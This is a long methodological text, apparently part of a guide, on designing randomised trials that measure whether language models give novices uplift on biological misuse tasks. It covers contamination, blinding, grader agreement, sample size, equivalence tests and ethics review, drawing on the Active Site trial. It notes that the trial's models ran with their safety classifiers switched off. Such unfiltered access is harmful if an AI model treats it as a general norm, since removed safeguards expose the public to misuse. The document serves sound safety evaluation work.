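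Chance can also produce arms of unequal size. If a team tosses a coin for each of 40 people, there is about a 15 percent chance of a 25–15 split or worse. Blocked randomisation prevents this by grouping people into small blocks, for instance of four, and assigning two from each block to each arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this method for trials with fewer than 500 participants. The block size should vary, because a coordinator who knows that every block has four people can work out the fourth assignment from the first three. A team that stratifies makes a separate list of assignments for each stratum.

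The team should assign participants to arms as late as possible, after consent, baseline tests and training, because anyone who drops out after assignment still counts in the main analysis.

### Expectations and disappointment

There is no placebo for a language model, so participants, unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, know whether they have the real treatment. This may change how hard they work. People who hoped for the model and did not get it may give up sooner, which makes uplift look larger, or work harder to prove a point, which makes it look smaller. People who did get it may become more motivated, or may relax and leave the thinking to the model.

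In the Active Site trial, people in the control arm became significantly more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that language models would have helped them, while people in the treatment arm became less convinced that the models were helping. Even so, the two arms seem to have put in similar effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, both arms rated their effort at 5.7 on average in the first week, and by the eighth week the control arm averaged 5.4 and the treatment arm 5.1. There is no sign that the control arm became discouraged, though self-ratings are a crude measure of effort and people who had left the trial no longer gave any.

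Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between minimising participants' expectations as a distortion and treating them as part of realistic AI use. In a misuse study, the choice should differ by arm. The treatment arm's hopes belong in the estimate, because a real attacker with a chatbot also expects it to help. The team should try to reduce the control arm's disappointment, because it comes from losing a draw for the model, which has not happened to a real attacker without one. Equal pay and a promise of access to the model afterwards both help.

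Bonuses can also be made fair to the control arm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. They based each person's bonus on their rank among people in the same arm with a similar level of education. With a rule like this, people in the control arm do not have to compete with people who have AI, but this can reassure them only if they know about the rule.

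Researchers can blind participants when the control arm gets an earlier model. Both arms can use the same chat window with no model name, so that participants start with the same expectations, although some may guess their arm from the quality of the answers.

### Keeping everyone else blind

Staff, graders and analysts don't need to know who is in which arm. In the Active Site trial, each participant submitted samples under a random code, such as WZQZ, and used a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", day to day. Participants had to keep the code secret. The arms worked in separate rooms, so whoever collected the samples would know which arm they came from. For this reason, two couriers with no part in the design, assessment or analysis collected them all. They were the only staff who knew the assignments. Samples from both arms were mixed and assessed in batches, so assessors couldn't tell a sample's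 arm from when it arrived.

Blinding also reduces bias in decisions made after the samples have been measured. An analyst who knows which participants were in which arm can unintentionally settle doubtful cases in favour of the result she expects. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned the assignments, and three outsiders who did not know the assignments decided which participants had attended enough sessions for the secondary analysis.

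### How contamination dilutes an effect

Suppose 20 percent of people succeed with the internet alone and 40 percent succeed with the model. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses the model and gains the full benefit, that arm's success rate rises to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 percent, and the measured effect falls from 20 points to 15. The sample a trial needs is roughly proportional to one divided by the square of the effect, so the team now needs (20 ÷ 15)² ≈ 1.8 times as many participants. In general, if a share c of the control arm gains the full benefit, the measured effect is (1 − c) times the true effect, and the sample needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − c)².

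| Share of control arm gaining the full benefit | A true 20-point effect appears as | Sample needed, relative to no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 18 points | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 15 points | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 times |

A larger sample makes it easier to detect the diluted effect, but the estimate is still too low.

In the Active Site trial, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Even if the other 11 had all gained the full benefit of AI, the measured effect would be only about 14 percent too small, and the 13.5-point difference in cell culture would correspond to a true difference of about 16 points. Unless many of the 65 were lying, this much contamination cannot explain why the trial found no clear uplift on the core tasks.

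Control participants are more likely to use AI when a study is unsupervised. Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment online, and participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos, more than 15 times the hourly minimum wage, for about 20 minutes' work. They estimate that about 13 percent of the control group used outside AI. If those people got the full benefit of AI, its true effect would be about 15 percent larger than the measured one.

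### Spillover and the unit of assignment

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, in which AI affects people in the control arm indirectly, for example through a tip from someone in the treatment arm. Such tips make uplift look smaller. Shared equipment can have the opposite effect. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood and spoils the next user's samples. If people in the treatment arm start more experiments and leave more mess, the control arm's results could suffer and uplift would look too large.

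Education researchers often limit spillover by assigning whole classes or schools to an arm instead of individual pupils. Pupils in a class talk to each other, and a teacher who has learned a new method can't easily avoid using it with half of them. Assigning whole classes keeps the arms apart but reduces precision, because pupils in the same class tend to have similar results, so each extra pupil adds less information. The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in results that lies between classes rather than within them. With classes of 20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a trial that assigns whole classes needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually to reach the same precision.

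That is more than the 1.8 times needed to make up for contamination in a quarter of the control arm. Assigning whole groups is therefore an inefficient remedy for modest leakage, although it gives an unbiased estimate if the groups stay apart. It also requires many groups. If the Active Site trial had given models to everyone in the morning session and nobody in the afternoon, it would have had one group per arm, and nobody could have separated the effect of the models from that of the time of day. Hong and colleagues instead assigned individuals within each session and put the two arms in separate rooms.

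### Keeping AI out of the control arm

No single barrier is enough, so teams combine several.

| Countermeasure | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked devices supplied by the study | Chatbot apps and websites during sessions | Participants' own phones and computers |
| Network blocks | AI websites and AI search summaries | AI tools that nobody thought to block; mobile data |
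| Separate rooms or staggered sessions | Overheard tips and shared equipment | Friends who meet elsewhere |
| Usage logs | AI use on study devices; people in the treatment arm who never open the model | Anything done on other devices |
| Amnesty questionnaire | Use that nobody noticed | People who lie or do not reply |

Besides blocking AI tools, the Active Site trial recorded which applications and websites participants used, and it forbade both arms to study the tasks at home. This ban is hard to enforce, and it makes the trial less realistic because a real attacker could study at home. Without it, though, the control arm would have had many more chances to consult a chatbot.

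In an amnesty questionnaire, the team asks participants at the end of the study whether they broke the rules and promises not to penalize them for admitting it. Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they would remove those who admit it from the data. This is a mistake in the main analysis, because only people in the control arm can break a ban on AI, so all the removals would come from that arm. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis and then check whether the result changes without the rule-breakers. Hong and colleagues did this for the four people who admitted using AI, and their conclusions stayed the same.

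Software for detecting AI-written text is a poor way to catch rule-breakers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that these detectors are often opaque and may soon be out of date as models change. It also warns that measures against AI use can backfire by drawing attention to AI and making participants suspicious of one another. Supervised sessions give much better oversight but need more staff. When a trial may influence whether a company releases a model, supervising the control arm is usually worth the extra staff.

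### Writing a rubric and training graders

Machines produced most of the measurements in the Active Site trial. A cell counter, for example, is not biased towards either arm. Written plans need human judgement, so graders need a rubric, which is a list of what earns marks.

A specialist should write the rubric before anyone has seen the participants' answers, basing it on the steps that the threat scenario requires. Two graders working separately should be able to agree on whether an answer meets each item. "States the temperature at which the cells should be kept" is a better item than "shows a good understanding of cell culture". The rubric also needs a rule for answers that contain both right and wrong suggestions. Someone with a chatbot can easily list ten options, one of which will often be right, so the grader should count only the option the participant chose or deduct marks for the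 wrong ones.

To train graders, the team can have them all mark the same 20 or so pilot answers, compare their marks and reword any rubric item they read differently. The graders start on the real answers once their agreement reaches a level set in advance. Later, the team can mix in a few of the practice answers to check whether any grader has become stricter or more lenient.

### Hiding the signs of AI-written text

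Graders who are not told which arm an answer came from may still be able to guess. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, answers written with access to models were about 38 words longer on average, and the share containing step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. A grader who notices these differences may give extra credit for fluent prose or mark an answer down because she dislikes chatbots.

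*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises removing file metadata and shuffling the answers, but an answer's style can still show graders which arm it came from. The simplest remedy is to have all participants fill in the same form, with short fields and word limits. A team could also have an editor or a language model rewrite every answer in one plain style, but the rewriting may fix mistakes or introduce new ones, so someone would have to compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

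To test the blinding, the team can ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because graders may correctly assume that the good answers came from people with AI. Comparing guesses among answers with similar scores helps to show whether graders relied on quality or on other clues to the arm.

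### Measuring agreement between graders

At least two graders should mark each answer, or a good-sized random sample of answers, without seeing each other's marks. For pass-or-fail decisions, the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

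Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 plans, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they had each passed the same number of plans at random, they would both have passed 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the plans and both failed 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875, so chance agreement is 0.575. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 0.53, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 80 percent figure suggests.

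The difference matters most when few plans pass, as is common in misuse studies. If two graders each pass five plans out of 100 and only two of those plans are the same, they agree on 94 percent of plans, but kappa is only 0.37. They agree mostly on obvious failures and disagree about most of the plans that might be dangerous.

For scores on a scale, researchers again use the intraclass correlation, with answers in place of classes. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Some versions ignore a constant difference in strictness between graders, and others count it as error. If both graders mark every answer, a constant difference affects the two arms equally. If they divide the answers between them, each should get the same mix of answers from the two arms, or the stricter grader could lower one arm's average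 more than the other's.

### What unreliable grading costs

Inconsistent grading makes uplift harder to detect, as contamination does. Suppose plans written with the model are truly 8 points better on average, and the true quality of plans within each arm has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standardised effect is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 0.8. If the graders' inconsistency adds as much variance as the real differences do, reliability is 0.5. The average difference is still 8 points, but the standard deviation of the scores rises to √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, and the effect falls to 8 ÷ 14.1 = 0.57. In general, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The required sample size is multiplied by one over the reliability, so here it doubles.

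Averaging the scores of several graders recovers part of the loss.

| Graders per answer | Reliability of the average | A true effect of 0.8 appears as | Sample needed, relative to perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.25 times |

A team that would need 200 participants with one grader needs 150 with two. Paying a second grader usually costs less than paying 50 more participants for days or weeks of work. This calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If both graders overrate the same fluent but unworkable plan, averaging their scores doesn't correct the error.

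When two graders' scores differ slightly, the team can average them. When they differ more, or when one grader passes a plan and the other fails it, a third grader who knows neither the arm nor the earlier marks should decide. Asking the two graders to talk until they agree avoids the expense of a third, but the more senior or more confident one may prevail. Whichever method the team uses, it should report how closely the graders agreed before any discussion, since agreement afterwards is weak evidence of how clear the rubric was.

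### Language models as graders

Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply and without fatigue. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used them to classify participants' writing, with the condition of each text withheld. The length and layout of a text could still have revealed its condition, as they could to a human grader.

A model grader may also give too high a mark to text that resembles its own. In an uplift study this would raise scores mainly in the treatment arm and look like uplift. High agreement between repeated runs of one model does not rule out this bias, because each run may make the same mistake. The team should have specialists mark a random sample from each arm, then compare their marks with the model's separately for each arm. If the model marks 5 points too high in the treatment arm alone, it adds 5 points of false uplift, while the same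 error in both arms leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A model that passes this check can be the second grader for every answer, with one specialist as the first grader and another to settle large disagreements. The team should use one fixed version of the model and grade both arms over the same period, so that an update cannot affect one arm more than the other.

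## Setting the sample size and reading a null result

Contamination and inconsistent grading both shrink the effect a trial measures, and a smaller effect takes more participants to detect. A team has to calculate how many it needs before recruiting. The same calculation helps readers interpret a null result, because a trial that is too small will usually find no significant difference whether or not the model helped.

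### The formula for two success rates

For a success-or-failure endpoint, each arm needs approximately

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

participants, where

- p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the team expects in the treatment and control arms (p₂ is the rate that earlier formulas called p₀);
- α is the chance of a false alarm, meaning a significant result when the model makes no difference;
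- β is the chance of missing an effect of size p₁ − p₂, so that 1 − β is the statistical power;
- z₁₋α and z₁₋β are the points on the standard bell curve with those shares of the curve below them: 1.645 for 95 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and 0.84 for 80 percent;
- p(1 − p) is the variance of one person's result, which is largest when half of people succeed.

The observed difference between the arms varies by chance around the true difference, with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n). A result is significant at a one-sided 5 percent level if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 90 percent of trials to be significant, the true difference has to be 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. The formula comes from setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors and solving for n.

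A one-sided test checks only whether the model helps participants, while a two-sided test also checks whether it hinders them, and so uses a critical value of 1.96 instead of 1.645. The earlier figure of 130 people per arm to detect a difference between 12 and 3 percent assumed a two-sided test. A one-sided test would need about 103 per arm.

### Active Site's plan and what happened to it

With the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the Active Site trial (18.8 and 40.4 percent), a one-sided 5 percent level and 90 percent power, the formula gives

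n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.241 + 0.153) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

per arm. They planned for about 75, which is what a common variant of the formula gives when it uses the average of the two rates to set the significance line. They aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts and got 153.

When dropouts count as failures, they also shrink the measured effect, so adding a few people is not quite enough. If the planning rates describe people who stay, and 16 percent leave, the success rates fall to 15.7 and 33.8 percent and the trial needs about 93 people per arm.

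The larger problem was the assumed control rate of 18.8 percent, which the team had built from guesses about single tasks. One guess was that 58.5 percent of the control arm would succeed at molecular cloning, but only 18 percent did, and 6.6 percent finished all the core tasks. At that rate, a model that doubled the odds of success would raise completion to about 12.3 percent, a gain of less than 6 points. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds (the formula gives 34) and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. A trial would need about 315 people per arm, four times as many as they had, to have 80 percent power to detect a doubling.

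Outside forecasters were closer on the whole. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and superforecasters, whose median forecasts were 12 percent for the control arm and 27 percent for the treatment arm. At those rates, the trial would have had about 77 percent power. At the superforecasters' lower medians of 8 and 16 percent, it would have had only about 46 percent. Active Site first contacted the forecasting team in August 2025, the last month of the laboratory work, which was too late to change the sample. A team planning a trial now could collect forecasts first and calculate power across their full range instead of for one best guess.

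### The smallest effect a trial can detect

If the number of participants is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. The table shows the success rate the treatment arm would need, with the gain in percentage points in brackets, assuming a one-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

| People per arm | Control rate 6.6% | Control rate 20% | Control rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
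| 10 | 50% (+44) | 68% (+48) | 94% (+44) |
| 30 | 30% (+24) | 49% (+29) | 79% (+29) |
| 75 | 20% (+14) | 38% (+18) | 70% (+20) |
| 300 | 13% (+6) | 29% (+9) | 60% (+10) |

The figures for 10 per arm are rough and, if anything, too optimistic. When successes are few, researchers use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the successes between the arms. Hong and colleagues switched to it before they knew who was in which arm. If one of ten people in the control arm succeeds, at least six of ten in the treatment arm must succeed for the test to give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

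Numbers like these lead some researchers to stop aiming for statistical significance. After a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", because regulators do not currently use these studies for go/no-go decisions and need to know how AI changes what people do. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a description of ten people cannot separate the model's help from luck, and some developers do use uplift results to decide what to fix before a release. McCaslin and colleagues make the more modest request that a report state clearly which effects the study was and wasn't large enough to detect.

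### Getting more precision from the same people

Recruiting 315 people per arm for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive, so teams look for ways to learn more from each participant, though each method relies on an assumption.

Graded outcomes usually help most when few people finish. If progress on a task follows a bell curve, a pass mark that half of the participants reach discards about a third of the information in the full scale, and one that 6.6 percent reach discards nearly three quarters. These figures assume that access to the AI model moves everyone along the scale by about the same amount. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to participants' furthest steps makes a similar assumption, that access multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. But in molecular cloning, the treatment arm was ahead at every step except the last,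 which matters most for a safety decision.

Baseline covariates are traits measured before assignment that predict the outcome. If a trait has correlation r with the outcome, adjusting for it cuts the required sample by a share of about r², so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by a quarter and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by 9 percent. It is hard to guess which traits will predict the outcome. In the Active Site trial, prior experience with biology or with language models did not predict success at cell culture, but a test of nonverbal reasoning did, and adjusting for it might have cut the required sample by about a tenth. However, the team gave that test at the end, when only 127 people took it. Researchers should choose the covariates in advance, because trying several and keeping the most favorable result raises the false-alarm rate above α. They should also convert the adjusted result back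 into a difference in success rates, because an adjusted odds ratio is a different quantity from an unadjusted one.

Giving each participant several tasks averages out luck on any one of them. If each person does m similar tasks and results on any two have correlation ρ, the trial needs [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m times as many people as with one task. With ρ = 0.5, four tasks cut the sample to 62.5 percent of its one-task size. No number of tasks can cut it below half, because extra tasks give more information about the people in the study but not about anyone else.

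When the same people work both with and without the model, the order matters too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the group's improvement includes whatever a second day of work alone would have added. The study's other comparison, between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it, doesn't have this problem.

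### Pooling evidence with a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible, and combines it with the data to give a probability for every possible effect. Its 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true effect, provided that the model and the prior are right. The attraction for uplift studies is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each task borrows from the others. In simplified form,

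pooled estimate = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average over all tasks), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the task's own estimate and τ is the spread of true effects across tasks. A noisy estimate gets little weight.

Suppose one task has a risk ratio of 0.8 and the average is 1.4. Analysts do this calculation on logarithms, so that doubling and halving count equally. With s = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, w is 0.1 and the pooled risk ratio is 1.32. If τ is 0.6 instead, w is 0.5 and the pooled risk ratio is 1.06. The result therefore depends heavily on τ, which is how much the model's help really differs from task to task, and five tasks are too few to estimate τ well.

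Hong and colleagues fitted four such statistical models and kept the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. For the core tasks, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, and the model's estimate was 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate changed direction because the treatment arm had done better on most of the individual tasks. If AI models help about equally throughout a workflow, 1.32 is the better estimate. But if they teach cell culture well and give wrong DNA sequences for cloning, pooling hides the step at which people fail. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a reason for a larger trial than as a finding of uplift.

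### What corrections for many comparisons do

If a model has no effect on any outcome, five independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. With 30 tests the chance is 79 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value has to be below 0.01. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with α ÷ 5, and if that is below the threshold, the next smallest with α ÷ 4, and so on until one fails.

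Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. A test with 80 percent power before a Bonferroni correction has about 56 percent after a correction for five tests and about 33 percent after one for 30. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their secondary outcomes because they considered each task a distinct skill and a correction too conservative. That is defensible for results that a team labels as secondary, but readers should apply the correction themselves. Among people who attended nearly every session, the p-value for cell culture was 0.025, which would not meet the threshold of 0.0125 after a correction for the four tasks.

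Gupta and colleagues did correct for multiple comparisons, and they added two more requirements. They declared "material uplift" only if some measure of plan quality rose significantly and by at least 10 percent of its range, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who revised with it. If each comparison has 80 percent power and the two are independent, both will detect a real effect only 64 percent of the time. This strict rule makes a positive finding, such as the one they report for radiological plans, fairly convincing, but it makes their finding of no material uplift in biology much weaker. The biology study compared 49 people who began with the model to 90 who worked without it. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations with a two-sided test, or about 0.7 after correcting for, say, 30 comparisons.

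### Start with the interval

A reader of a null result should look first at the confidence interval. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the difference in completion rate was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so the models may have hindered people or roughly doubled the rate.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, puts the uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times and concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That range comes from the pooled model, so it is narrower than the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 from the observed counts. With either range, the conclusion holds if "large" means the 21.6 points the team had planned to detect, but not if it includes a doubling.

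It is also too simple to call the trial underpowered and leave it there. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. At a control rate of 6.6 percent, the Active Site trial had about 86 percent power to detect a gain of that size, and its interval excludes one. (Researchers should calculate power for an effect they care about. Power calculated for the effect they happened to observe is only the p-value in another form.)

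The people Parry and colleagues surveyed seem to have read the null result in roughly this way. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### Ruling out an effect that would matter

A team can call uplift negligible only if it set a threshold for what counts as negligible before seeing the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for such a threshold but leaves the number to the team. Gupta and colleagues chose 10 percent of the scale's range, which is simple but arbitrary. On a scale for the probability that an attack causes mass casualties, a rise from 1 to 9 percent would count as negligible.

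A better approach is to base the threshold on the expected harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with models and 5 percent without. The median forecast of an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If risk rises in proportion to uplift, an uplift of 5 percentage points adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, or an expected 100 deaths a year at the lower end of that definition. These figures are guesses, and the forecasters may have taken a large uplift as a sign of general AI progress rather than as the cause of the extra risk. Still, the calculation gives people specific assumptions and figures to dispute.

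Once the team has a threshold δ, it can run an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least δ, rather than the usual null of no effect, and the team tests whether the data contradict it. A full equivalence test checks both directions, but only the upper one matters for misuse. The team concludes that uplift is below δ if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval is below δ. If the model makes no difference, the earlier sample size formula applies with δ in place of p₁ − p₂.

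| Uplift to rule out, at a control rate of 6.6% | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 |
| 5 points | 305 |
| 2 points | 1,906 |

In the Active Site trial, the one-sided upper limit is about 5.4 points. The trial therefore rules out a 10-point gain on these tasks but narrowly fails to rule out a 5-point gain. Nobody set a threshold in advance, so these comparisons are only illustrative.

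Equivalence tests also remove the advantage a developer gets from running a small study. With 10 people per arm, a standard significance test would show "no significant uplift" about nine times in ten even if the model doubled the odds of success. If the developer instead had to show that uplift was below 5 points, it could not do so with those 20 people. A claim that uplift is negligible on *every* one of five tasks needs no Bonferroni correction, because a model that gives more than negligible uplift on even one task has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that task's test.

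### Could anything have hidden an effect?

A narrow interval around zero is reassuring only if the study could have shown an effect. The tasks may have been so hard that everyone failed, or the handout may have given participants the same information the model would have. The model may have refused to help, or may have been a generation behind by the time people read the results. In the Active Site trial, refusals are an unlikely explanation because the providers' safety classifiers were off. The age of the models is a more plausible one, since GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended.

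The hardest explanation for a null result to rule out is that participants didn't use the model well. METR points out that many people may be slow to learn, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the treatment arm never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. METR also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the effect in the real world.

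Drug trials partly solve this problem by including a treatment already known to work. An uplift trial could add a small third arm given a good written protocol or an hour a day with an experienced technician. If this arm does no better than the control arm, the task could not have shown uplift from a language model either. If it does much better and the model arm does not, the null result can be attributed to the model and its users rather than to the task.

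### Missed effects and false alarms

The usual settings, 5 percent for α and 20 percent for β, limit false alarms more strictly than misses. That suits a journal trying to keep out false discoveries. For a dangerous capability, the priority may need to be reversed, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards while a miss may contribute to an attack. A decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss should act when the probability of material uplift exceeds C ÷ (C + M), where C is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. If M is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent.

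Accepting a higher risk of a false alarm to reduce the risk of a miss need not require more people. The sample-size formula adds the z-values for the two risks, so the 315 people per arm that give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of a miss would also give a 20 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of a miss. In a trial the size of Active Site's, raising the false-alarm risk (α) to 20 percent would increase the power to detect a doubling of the odds from about a third to about two thirds.

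*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, recommends a stricter α of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A two-sided test at that level raises the required sample from 315 people to about 680. There are good reasons to be strict even in misuse research. Safeguards that block legitimate biology questions hinder scientists every day, and people will be slower to heed warnings if earlier ones rested on weak evidence. Small studies also exaggerate effects. With 76 people per arm, a difference has to reach nearly 8 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 5.8 points, every significant result overstates it. And if every null result can be dismissed by pointing to unskilled users or an old model, no study could reassure anyone.

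These objections are strong against announcing uplift on thin evidence but much weaker against taking precautions on it, because a developer can relax precautions after a larger trial. The strict threshold should therefore apply to scientific claims that a model gives uplift. Before releasing a model, and especially before an irreversible step such as publishing its weights, the developer should have to show that uplift is below a limit set in advance. A trial too small to show that should not count as evidence of safety.

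## Ethics review, preregistration and publication

The study protocol specifies the sample size, the endpoint and the limit below which uplift counts as negligible. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, should approve the protocol before the first participant starts. The board has good reason to ask about sample size, because a trial too small to answer the research question exposes people to risk for little knowledge.

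A laboratory study also needs review by a biosafety committee, which judges whether the organisms, equipment and room are safe. Active Site obtained approval from such a committee and from Advarra, a commercial IRB, which approved every amendment to the protocol.

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on ethics review, covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. Active Site's three named funders are private, so the rule may not have applied to its trial. It also may not apply to a developer that pays contractors to test its own model. Such a developer should still seek review, because its participants face the same risks as those in research the rule covers.

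### What an ethics board reviews

Under the US Common Rule, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a review board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants. It must also find that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the expected knowledge.

Participants in a misuse study should know what the research is for, but a recruitment notice that mentions biological weapons may put off ordinary applicants and attract a few who intend harm. The team can keep the notice neutral and explain the purpose in the consent form, before assigning anyone to an arm. If the ethics board lets the team withhold the purpose until the end of the study, the team should then give participants a full explanation and a chance to withdraw their data.

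Participants must be able to leave without losing too much money. Hong and colleagues told people in their study that they could withdraw and still be paid for time already worked, but they also paid a bonus for completing the protocol. At an assumed $25 an hour, 156 hours of work earns $3,900. On top of that, a $300 bonus would encourage people to stay, but one of $4,000 could keep someone in a laboratory where she no longer felt safe. Milestone bonuses also risk rewarding people for taking shortcuts with safety.

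Withdrawal also affects the analysis. Two people in the treatment arm of the Active Site trial withdrew within 48 hours without opening any of the models, and both still count as failures in the main analysis. The consent form should therefore explain that the team will keep a record of who withdrew and when, even if it deletes their other data.

Participants in the trial completed biosafety training online and in person, and safety officers watched them throughout. These precautions can conflict with a design in which nobody may teach the participants anything, because an officer who stops a dangerous procedure may also reveal the correct one. Officers therefore need written rules on what they may say, and the rules must be the same in both arms.

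Privacy needs more attention in these studies than in most laboratory research. Hong and colleagues used monitoring software that recorded applications, active windows, documents and screen time. Chat logs can reveal more than any of these, because people tell chatbots about their health and their worries. In a misuse study the logs may also contain requests that look criminal to anyone who doesn't know a researcher asked for them. The team should provide study accounts, store names separately from the logs and limit who can read them.

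Paskov and colleagues deleted their interview recordings once they had anonymised transcripts. Deleting chat logs as quickly would protect participants but prevent later research, such as the reanalysis of the Active Site conversations by Rodriguez and colleagues. It would be better to ask participants in advance whether outside researchers may use an anonymised copy of their logs.

### Risks to everyone else

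Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This keeps a board from blocking research because it dislikes the political implications. But the worst harm an uplift study could do is help someone carry out an attack years later, and a board that follows the rule closely may leave that harm out of its assessment.

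SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends a somewhat wider remit in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It says boards should consider risks to people outside a study, especially those who don't know about the risk and can't protect themselves. It would limit this duty, and it encourages boards to rely on expert bodies where those exist. Most of its examples concern people close to a participant, such as relatives who might catch a virus from someone in a gene therapy trial.

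SACHRP suggests describing such risks by their probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. An uplift study is very unlikely to contribute to an attack, but the harm would be enormous if it did. Researchers can foresee this risk in general terms, but it is causally remote because another person would have to decide to attack. Few ethics boards have members who can estimate these properties, so a team should consult specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

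Those specialists should distinguish the risk from teaching participants from the risk from publishing results. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, the 153 participants in the Active Site trial would include 0.00015 attackers on average. Their eight weeks of practice also add little risk because the world already has many trained biologists. But a publication can reach anyone looking for such information.

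The exception is a study that gives participants something they could not get elsewhere. The models in the Active Site trial had their safety classifiers off, and a malicious applicant might have valued access to them more than the laboratory practice. Participants could use the models only on study devices and during study hours, which was necessary for a fair comparison and also limited this risk.

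| Protection | What it guards against | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | Accidents and theft of a dangerous product | The skills may still transfer |
| Vetting of participants | People with known links to violence | Most people with bad intentions have no record |
| Secure study devices | Copying of hazardous answers; use of an unfiltered model at home | People can remember or write down what they read |
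| Confidentiality terms | Careless sharing of hazardous material | They won't deter someone who plans a crime |
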